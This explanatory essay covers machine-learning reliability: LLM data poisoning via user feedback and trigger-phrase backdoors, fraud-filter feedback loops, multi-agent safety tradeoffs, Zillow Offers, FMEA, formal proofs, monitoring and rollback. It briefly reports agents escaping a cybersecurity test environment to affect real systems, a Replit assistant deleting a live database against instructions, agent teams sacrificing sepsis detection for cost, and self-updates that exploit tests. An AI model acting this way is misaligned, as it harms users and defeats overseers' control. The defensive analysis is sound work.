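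Tay is weaker evidence about poisoning than its fame suggests. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes Tay as using people's replies to refine its conversational model, which would make the attack poisoning. But PCWorld noted that Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked. Many observers believed that Tay both repeated phrases on request and learned them. If it only repeated them, the attack affected its outputs but not its training.

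*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) used controlled experiments to study an attacker with an ordinary user account, who could write prompts and rate answers but could not edit the training data. The researchers simulated this attacker's feedback, mixed it with ordinary feedback and trained a small open model on the result. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model chose a false claim over a true one between 51 and 65 per cent of the time on questions about invented things, up from 5 per cent. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would have missed the attack.

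The attack worked much less well when the model had to answer in its own words. False claims about invented things and false financial news rarely appeared then. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16 per cent of answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming habits carried over more easily, appearing in 60 per cent of open-ended coding answers. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned. They tested only small open models, and companies may screen feedback in ways that would stop the attack.

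Adding honest data gives less protection than one might expect. In the financial news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to pick the false headline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent with no poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in training on web text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish in response to a hidden trigger phrase, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which at 0.1 per cent would have meant about 155,000 documents for the largest model.

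Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar trigger. The experiments don't show how many documents it would take to poison a much larger model or to produce subtler behaviour. But they undermine the idea that a large training set is safe because any one contributor supplies so little of it.

One defence is to decide which records to trust before learning from them. *WAPP* (2026) applies this to a web firewall that learns its rules from live traffic. The payment company might do the same by training only on customers with a long history. Its next filter would have little data on new customers, so the protection against poisoning would create an offline-online mismatch.

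### Three retraining rounds

The payment company can have trouble even if nobody tampers with its training data. Suppose shops on its platform start selling gift cards soon after the filter's release. The company retrains the filter three times and labels every blocked payment as fraud. It checks each version on the original test set, which contains no gift cards. Disputes arrive slowly, so at each check the company knows about only half of the frauds the current version has missed.

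The numbers below are invented. Counts are per 100,000 payments, of which 200 are always attempted frauds. The apparent detection rate is the number of blocked payments divided by the total number of blocked or disputed payments.

| Version | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Actual average loss | Loss on old test set | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 100 | 2.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 97% |
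| First retraining | 70 | 100 | 7.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 87% |
| Second retraining | 16 | 700 | 5.1 cents | 2.5 cents | 99% |
| Third retraining | 80 | 1,000 | 13.0 cents | 2.5 cents | 97% |

Before the first retraining, a gang moves half its fraud to gift cards. Many cardholders haven't disputed these payments yet, so the training data label the payments as honest. The new version misses most of the gift-card fraud, and testing it on the old test set can't reveal this.

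By the second retraining, the disputes have come in. The new version blocks nearly every gift card purchase that resembles the gang's, including 600 by honest customers. Those customers have no charge to dispute, so the harm doesn't show up in the labels. Disputes fall, so this looks like the best version so far.

The gang then switches from gift cards to groceries, where half of its frauds get through. The third version of the filter was trained on 700 honest payments labelled as fraud, so it blocks gift cards even more widely, and the gang still seems to the company to be buying them. Because disputes have risen, the company may also conclude that the filter is too lenient and tighten it, blocking still more honest customers. The apparent detection rate is the same as at the start, but the true rate has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent.

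A new test set built from the latest logs would put the third version's loss at 4 cents instead of 13, because it would count no false alarms and only half the missed frauds. The company needs better labels before it replaces the test set. It could get some by letting through a random 1 per cent of blocked payments, or about 11 in every 100,000 payments. Roughly ten of those 11 would turn out to be honest.

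Studies reviewed in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirm that monitoring only the inputs can miss a change in what thieves buy. *FraudFox* (2026), a design for a fraud system that adapts to fraudsters, uses new labels to adjust how much it relies on each of several classifiers. It treats the weight given to each label as a separate problem, because recent labels may be more relevant but fraudsters can try to manipulate the system.

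### Good decisions that fail together

Inside a company, one team's model can be part of another team's environment. In Bottou's example, a second team prints most of the first team's random recommendations in smaller type. Bottou added that the first team's later experiments would also mislead it. Whenever the team tried an improvement to its click model, a randomised test would show a loss, and the team would conclude that its original model was right.

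Suppose 5 per cent of visitors click on the current recommendation, and 6 per cent would click on a new one in normal type but only 3 per cent in small type. The first team correctly finds in its A/B test that the new item does worse on the current page, which uses small type for it. The second team could test larger type for all the random items, but most of them are poor, so that test would probably fail too. The teams would have to vary the item and the type size together, and look at the results for each item, to discover the better page.

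*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the general problem as "changing anything changes everything". Training sets all of a model's parameters together, so a change to one input can alter how much the model should rely on every other. Suppose the payment company's address checker has always given risk scores 10 points too low, and the fraud filter has learned to treat a score of 40 as dangerous. If the address team corrects its scores, addresses that used to score 30 will score 40, and the filter will block honest customers. The more accurate address checker will make the product worse until the company retrains the filter.

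### Teams of AI agents

Two studies from late 2026 found similar problems when several language-model agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine used the same model and shared the same goal.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95 per cent brought the average to $1,445. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice.

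Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a good single-agent result nor a small gap on one task shows how safely a team will behave on another task.

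Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a shared problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice the harm and to try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap. The language model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

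The remedies are better evidence because the researchers introduced them experimentally. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification, and one agent was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. This brought teams back to about the single agent's level on the sepsis task. On the recommender task, it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. All the models tested were Claude models. The single agent's choice is only a benchmark, not necessarily the right tradeoff, because the teams that caught fewer sepsis cases did save money, which was the other goal.

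In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people. In 77 simulated scenarios, users competed for a shared resource such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent coordinated everything or each user had a separate agent, usually able to send messages. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last shows how often an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

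| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

With the computing budget, many agents in large groups never acted. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to set priorities helped at every group size.

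A lead did not help when personal assistants placed group orders. An agent often completed the order before reading a message containing another user's request. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46 per cent succeeded with no changes, 47 per cent with a lead in charge of checkout, and 73 per cent with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 agents did better when they could share patient notes but couldn't message one another directly.

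### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, also bought homes to renovate and resell through a business called Zillow Offers. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the business. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow Offers bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, sold 3,032 and lost about $304 million. RISMedia (2021) reported that the company expected to write down about $550 million over two quarters and had about 9,800 homes in stock and 8,200 more under contract. The write-down works out to very roughly $31,000 for each of these homes.

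The company said it could not forecast prices well enough. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability "far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow Group, 2021). Two weeks earlier, the company had paused purchases and blamed a backlog of renovations caused by shortages of labour and supplies, as the Daily Herald reported. Both explanations may be true, because a forecast has to hold for longer when a renovation is delayed.

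The forecasting problem resembles a distribution shift. House prices had risen very fast during the pandemic, and Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for months later. Unlike a mistake about one home's kitchen, a mistake about the direction of the market affects every home in stock. Zillow bought three times as many homes as it sold that quarter, so its exposure to such a mistake was growing quickly.

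Outsiders often add that sellers had information the model lacked. Suppose a home is worth $300,000 and the model's offer is equally likely to be $280,000, $300,000 or $320,000. The average error is zero, but an owner who knows the home's value will refuse the lowest offer, so the company overpays by $10,000 on average for the homes it buys. Testing the model on all homes wouldn't reveal this. The mechanism is plausible, but Barton's explanation doesn't include it, and we can't tell from the reported losses how much of the overpayment it caused.

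*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) provides some evidence of feedback in a different Zillow product, the Zestimate, which is the price estimate that Zillow publishes for individual homes. Buyers rely on the Zestimate, so it can seem more accurate than it is, as in Veprikov and colleagues' house-price example. The algorithm's stated confidence dropped suddenly in June 2021, when Zillow made a major update. Connecting this with the losses would require showing that the same overconfidence affected Zillow's offers. Zillow's own purchases may also have raised prices in neighbourhoods where it bought many homes, but 9,680 purchases are too few to have moved the national market.

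Zillow's model may not have set the final prices. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* relays a Bloomberg report that Zillow had raised its algorithm's offers. If this second-hand account is right, part of the loss came from a business decision to pay more rather than from a prediction error.

Zillow's records could help separate these explanations. If the whole market had fallen short of the forecast, homes whose owners refused an offer would later have sold below their predicted prices by about as much as the homes Zillow bought. If sellers had used what they knew, the shortfall would be concentrated in the homes Zillow bought.

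## Failure analysis, monitoring and repair as an engineering programme

Pan and colleagues propose managing AI failures with the methods that reliability engineers use for machines. In their programme, engineers first define failure, set grades of severity and state the operating conditions. They then analyse how the system can fail, gather evidence, monitor live use, repair faults and renew the evidence after each change.

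### Severity and operating conditions

A definition of failure needs grades, because a simple count treats a misspelt receipt and a leak of card numbers alike. Pan and colleagues approximate the risk from an agent's rule violations as

Risk ≈ P(violation) × E[ severity | violation ]

Suppose one refund agent fails in 1 per cent of tasks, at a cost of €10 each time, and a second fails once in 100,000 tasks, at a cost of €10,000. Both lose 10 cents per task on average, but the company will soon notice the first agent's frequent small losses and can budget for them. The second agent has a 61 per cent chance of completing its first 50,000 tasks without a failure, so the company may think it is safe. Pan and colleagues warn that agents' failures are often mostly harmless, with a few catastrophic ones. A company therefore needs a separate limit for the worst grade of failure.

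The weights given to each severity grade also matter. Rabanser and colleagues count a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation. These weights may be adequate for comparing agents on a benchmark, but a company would consider one deleted customer database worse than four badly worded replies.

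It helps to state the operating conditions in a form that software can check. The fraud filter can then detect a payment from a country outside those conditions and send it to a person instead of relying on the score. It can't check whether a gang has found a blind spot, so the company has to cover that possibility in its failure analysis.

### A failure table for the fraud filter

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table of the ways a system can fail, with the cause and effect of each, how the company would notice it, and how to prevent it or limit the harm. For the fraud filter, a short version might look like this:

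| Failure family | Cause | Effect | How the company notices | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | A gang varies its payments until one passes, then repeats it | Many frauds at €100 each | Clusters of nearly identical payments, and disputes weeks later | Limits on repeated attempts, and tests by attackers who adapt |
| Changed conditions | Honest customers send gifts to unfamiliar addresses | Wrongly blocked payments at €5 each | More blocks and complaints in one season or country | Tests on December payments, and a separate threshold |
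| Training-serving skew | The live count of recent payments leaves out the current one | The score rises one payment too late | Differences between logged and recomputed inputs | One program for both counts |
| Feedback | The company labels every blocked payment as fraud | The next version repeats the wrongful blocks | Outcomes of blocked payments that it lets through at random | Random exploration, and labels only for known outcomes |

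In the traditional form of FMEA, engineers also rate each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. The feedback row would rank high because wrongly blocked customers don't appear in the disputes. But a rare leak of every card number might score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, the same as a common nuisance that scores 2 × 5 × 5, so engineers should review the most severe rows separately, whatever their score.

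A table by Pan and colleagues lists 12 failure modes of AI systems, several of them specific to agents. For example, an agent may rely on stale or planted memories. A warning sign of this is an unsupported claim that keeps recurring.

Failures can also be sorted into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks the result, the agent's conduct, and the wider network and its governance. One incident can involve all four. In some recent cybersecurity tests, agents found a network path out of the test environment, continued past its intended limits and affected real systems without authorisation, which also exposed weak oversight of the tests. Closing the network path would not fix the agents' conduct or the weak oversight.

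### Evidence and the ML Test Score

Before release, the company can run offline tests, shadow runs and a canary release. If no failures appear, it can use the 3/n rule to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. Ordinary tests rarely include the worst conditions, so Pan and colleagues also recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers run more tasks per day, feed in damaged or hostile inputs, or worsen the operating conditions. The payment company might replay a year of payments overnight with the service that supplies account ages switched off.

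Accelerated testing can show how an AI system fails and whether its safeguards work, but it doesn't give a failure rate for normal use, which it often does for hardware. Engineers can run an electronic part hot to make it age faster, then use a physical model to convert hours of testing into years of normal use. No comparable model converts an AI system's failures under injected faults into failures per year of live use.

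A company can also check whether it is running the right kinds of test. In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, listed 28 tests based on experience at Google, seven in each of four groups. A team earns half a point for a test that it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically on a repeated basis. The final score is the lowest group total:

Score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

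Here is an invented result for the payment company:

| Group | Example of a test | Automatic | By hand | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs stay within expected ranges | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Model | Quality is sufficient in every country | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Infrastructure | Engineers can return to an earlier model quickly | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Monitoring | Training and live inputs match | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

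The company has 15.5 points in all, but its score is 1.5. Breck and colleagues interpret this score as a first pass that may need more investment. If the company automates two more monitoring tests, the score rises to 3.5, which they consider appropriate for mission-critical systems. Automating another data test instead would leave the score at 1.5. Because the score is a minimum, a team can't make up for poor monitoring with thorough data checks.

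Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test was used by more than 80 per cent of them. One team ran a global service with no way to notice poor predictions in a single country. Another discovered that a thousand-line file creating its model's inputs had no tests. Comparing training inputs with live ones was perhaps the most important test, since skew between the two had caused problems for many teams, but it was one of the least used.

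The score measures which tests a team runs, not how well its system performs. Breck and colleagues checked it against general impressions of Google's systems, but did not test whether teams with higher scores had fewer incidents. None of the 28 tests covers attackers or a model's influence on its own training data. The payment company could therefore earn the maximum score of 7 even if its filter has a blind spot and learns from wrong labels.

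### Machine-checked proofs

For ordinary code, a proof can provide stronger evidence than any number of tests. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, used to take experts years, so it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

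Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic expressed the expected results of 239 such tests as properties to prove, and Claude wrote the proofs. Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof, then verified that the compiled test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, meaning that no such input can make them crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also patched bugs it found.

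These proofs cover every permitted input, including those an attacker would choose, so unlike a clean test record they limit the worst case.

The guarantee depends on a model of the computer in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86. This brings the method closer to common systems, but the proof covers only one program.

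A proof can also establish the wrong property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic had reported 16 sets of fixes after asking a model to formalise some of the company's code. Tolmach and Klaus accept that this is an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

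The payment company could prove that neither of its two programs for counting recent payments ever crashes, and one would still return 4 where the other returns 3. To rule that out, the company would have to prove that they always return the same number. It can't even write down the property it wants for the filter, because there is no exact definition of a fraudulent payment.

Proofs are more useful for the code that limits what a model can do. The company could prove that its software never approves a refund above €50, whatever the agent requests. But an agent could still issue 1,000 refunds of €50, so the company also needs to prove that the software enforces a daily limit. Even then, the proofs wouldn't show that the refunds go to the right customers.

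### Monitoring and late labels

Once the system is live, the company has to notice when it gets worse. It could raise an alarm whenever one day's error count is very high, but this can miss a small, lasting rise. The cumulative-sum rule, a standard method in quality control, adds up the excess over several days:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is today's error count, and k is an allowance set between the normal count and the smallest count worth catching. S starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of low counts doesn't hide a later rise. Suppose staff usually find two errors a day in a fixed-size sample of payments, and the company sets k to 2.5 and the alarm level to 3.

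| Day | Errors | S before the limit at zero | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 + 4 − 2.5 = 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 2.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 |

The alarm goes off on day four, although no single day looks very unusual.

If errors occur independently at an average of two a day, an alarm level of 3 produces a false alarm about every 20 days. An alarm level of 10 produces one a little under every two years, and detects a lasting rise to three errors a day after about 18 days on average. A rule that waits for eight errors in one day produces a false alarm every two and a half years, but takes about 12 weeks to detect the same rise. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing between such rules by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from late detection.

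The count of missed frauds is harder to monitor because disputes arrive late. If the company counts missed frauds by payment date, the latest days look better than they were. It can correct for the typical delay. If 40 per cent of disputes usually arrive within two weeks, eight disputes about payments from two weeks ago suggest a final total of about 20. But this correction fails if the delay changes, for example because a gang starts stealing small amounts that cardholders take longer to notice.

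Breck and colleagues suggest having people label a sample of recent cases, or checking that predicted probabilities still match outcomes. The company can also watch signals that are available immediately, such as the share of payments it blocks. A sudden change in that share is a reason to investigate, but the company can't tell from the change alone whether the filter has got worse or fraud has increased.

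### Counting failures against use

If the payment company counted errors in all payments instead of a fixed sample, the total would rise in December even if the filter worked as well as ever. The company would therefore need to raise k in proportion to the number of payments.

Collections of AI incidents often don't record how much the systems were used. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte Australia report for the government that cited nonexistent references, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. Such cases help engineers list possible failures, but not calculate a failure rate. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, incidents per use have fallen by a third, but only if the share of incidents that gets reported stayed the same.

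California's road-test records include mileage, so Pan and colleagues could estimate whether each company's disengagement rate was falling. They modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

exp(α + βt) × miles driven

where α sets the starting rate and exp(β) is the factor by which the rate per mile changes each month. The results cover 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019.

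| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

The rates for Cruise and Pony AI clearly fell. Cruise's rate fell by 7 per cent a month, which would amount to 58 per cent over a year. Waymo had the lowest rate, but there is no clear evidence that it was still falling, so Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor it rather than reporting progress. Zoox had driven too little for a firm conclusion.

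The intervals allow for disengagements that come in clusters. A simple Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what the model assumes, and Pony AI's was three times. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard errors by the square root of this ratio. Without the adjustment, Waymo's figures would have looked like weak evidence of improvement.

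The rate can fall because the cars drive better, but also because a company moved its tests to easier roads or changed which cars it used, and the totals don't separate these effects. Pan and colleagues also warn against adding collisions to the same count, since collisions are rarer and more severe. An equivalent record for agents would count tasks or tool calls as well as failures, but Pan and colleagues know of no long-term field dataset that does this.

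### Fallback, rollback and limited authority

The damage from a fault depends on how long it lasts:

Damage ≈ extra loss per day × (days to notice + days to stop)

In the earlier retraining example, the third version of the filter lost 10.5 cents more per payment than the original. At 100,000 payments a day, that is €10,500 a day. If the company takes 20 days to notice and one day to withdraw the filter, it loses €220,500. Cutting the withdrawal to an hour would save about €10,000, while noticing after five days would save €157,500. If an agent can issue thousands of refunds an hour, the time it takes to stop it could matter much more.

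Rollback means returning to an earlier version. Breck and colleagues advise practising it in normal conditions, so that the company finds out before an emergency if it doesn't work. The company needs to restore the old model together with its threshold and the code that prepares its inputs. Otherwise, a model trained on amounts in euros might receive amounts in cents. Rollback also brings back the old version's blind spots. It doesn't remove any wrong labels from the training data, so the company has to mark the records from the faulty period before it trains again.

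A fallback is a simpler system or a person that takes over when the main system is unavailable or can't handle a case. The payment company might use a few fixed rules and send large payments to staff for review. The company should test the fallback as carefully as the filter. In Anthropic's September tests with the stronger attacker, every successful coding attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model that handled flagged requests.

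Limiting an agent's authority reduces the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Permissions that excluded deletion would have prevented this regardless of whether the agent followed instructions. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving the agent as little access as an untrusted program.

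Another proposal is for separate software, which the agent can't alter, to check each action before it takes effect. Depending on the risk, this software can record the action, pause it, ask a person, block it or isolate the whole system. Fixed rules can stop forbidden actions, but a series of individually permitted actions can still do harm. For example, an agent might look up a customer's address, change the delivery details and then send a replacement card. Catching this requires checking the whole sequence, and a learned model used for that check can make mistakes.

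### Incident review

After an incident, engineers record what happened, find the cause, make a change and check whether it worked. Reliability engineers call this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. For an agent, the record should include the task, the versions of the model and tools, the information it retrieved, its actions and permissions, and how the company recovered. Pan and colleagues treat retraining, a new policy or a tighter permission as a repair, like replacing a worn part in a machine.

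Checking a repair takes more data than one might expect. Suppose an agent had 12 incidents in 400,000 tasks before a change and 4 in 200,000 afterwards. The rate fell by a third, but at the old rate the company would expect 6 incidents in 200,000 tasks and would still have a 29 per cent chance of seeing 4 or fewer. Companies also tend to make repairs after an unusually bad month, so the next month will often look better even if the repair did nothing. To separate the repair's effect from chance, the company could first release it to a random half of customers.

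A review can also stop too early. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, criticises accident reports that end with a software or human failure without explaining why the people involved acted as they did. If an employee approves a fraudulent refund, for example, retraining them may help less than finding out that the screen hid the delivery address or that managers rewarded speed. Fixing such a cause can prevent several kinds of incident.

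### When evidence expires

Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects, since reliability evidence covers only the configuration in use.

| What changes | Why earlier results may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Model | The new version can make different mistakes even with the same average score |
| Prompt | One added instruction can affect the answer to every request |
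| Tool | A payment tool that starts reading amounts in cents turns a €50 refund into 50 cents |
| Data source | A new scale for address risk can move honest payments above the blocking threshold |

The last two changes may happen without the company's knowledge. Breck and colleagues note that an outside source can change what its data mean while the values still look normal, so automatic checks may miss the change. They advise teams to follow the announcements of every service they depend on and to make sure each provider knows who is using its data.

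Retesting everything after every change would take too many resources, but it is hard to tell which parts a change affects when all of a model's parameters depend on one another. A reasonable compromise is to run a small, broad set of tests after every change and the full set after large changes and on a regular schedule. The written case for the system's reliability should state which changes require new tests.

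Frequent releases limit what a company can prove about any one version. Suppose it changes an agent's prompt every week and staff check 1,000 random tasks each week. Even if they find no failures, the 3/n rule only supports a claim that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of tasks fail. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 tasks would take about 30 weeks of checks with the prompt unchanged. The company can combine results from several versions, but it then has to argue that the changes didn't affect the failures in question.

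Evidence also goes out of date when the company changes nothing, because customers and fraudsters change. Breck and colleagues suggest giving a small share of users older models and measuring how much worse those models do. If last month's filter performs almost as well as the current one but last year's does badly, the company has a rough idea of how often to retrain and retest.

Systems that update themselves need the same controls. Pan and colleagues propose treating each lasting self-update as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after the update. They also want a person to approve important changes. Without these controls, a system could improve its score by exploiting the test and carry that fault into its next update.

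### Whether classical methods carry over

Pan and colleagues conclude that classical reliability engineering provides a usable foundation for AI, though it needs new measurements and safeguards. But the simplest classical calculations assume that failures are independent, which is risky when components share weaknesses, as stacked filters can. If three checkers each miss 1 per cent of harmful actions, and a tenth of those misses come from a weakness they all share, all three will miss about one harmful action in 1,000, instead of the one in a million expected if their misses were independent.

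Pan and colleagues accept this and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that use the same model. But reliability engineers also have methods for dependent failures. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a self-driving car in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. They modelled the error rate of each module as

Rate = its own baseline + the errors triggered by other modules

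This described the failures better than models that treated the modules separately. The objection therefore rules out a common shortcut but not the wider approach. Getting the data is the harder problem, since companies would need detailed records of which errors led to others.

Changing conditions are a more serious problem for classical reliability models. These models can handle a failure rate that falls as engineers fix faults or rises as parts wear out, but they are much less suited to an attacker who can make a rare failure happen daily by choosing the inputs. Failure rates are still appropriate for ordinary use, but measuring how much effort an attacker needs to succeed, as adaptive tests do, is more informative for attacks.

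The most far-reaching objection is that accidents can happen when no part is broken. Leveson developed this argument in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, and now illustrates it with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a unit after maintenance and warming its reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

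The valves and the automatic system had worked as designed. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst didn't react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. More reliable valves would not have removed the cause.

The payment company's three rounds of retraining followed a similar pattern. The filter learned from the labels it received, staff followed the rule for labelling blocked payments, and the monitor counted disputes correctly. The losses came from how these parts worked together, and in particular from the company never learning about the honest customers it had blocked. An FMEA that examined each part separately could miss this.

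Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first identify the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. They look for actions that would be unsafe in some situation and work out what could cause them. For the payment company, one unsafe action is tightening the filter after a rise in disputes without knowing how many honest customers it already blocks.

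There is some evidence that Leveson's method finds problems that older methods miss. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where an expert team had used HAZOP, a standard method that examines deviations such as a blocked flow. The team's analysis produced 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another team, which did not know about the fire, used Leveson's method and found the flaw with less than half the people and time. The comparison covers only one plant, the two teams were different, and Leveson is not a neutral judge of the result. It also did not test FMEA or involve a learned model.

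The objection applies more to a narrow focus on components than to Pan and colleagues' whole proposal. They define failure for the whole system, include governance, and describe an accident with no obviously broken part, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. But they estimate risk from the probability and severity of failures, while Leveson judges it by how well the controls keep the system within safe limits.

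The payment company can usefully measure failure rates for missed frauds and wrongful blocks, which happen every day. Failure rates are much less useful for an agent that might send customer records to a stranger once in ten years, and analysing its permissions would be more informative. The case for classical methods is therefore strongest where failures are frequent and the company records how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how their recommended controls for agents affect reliability in the field.
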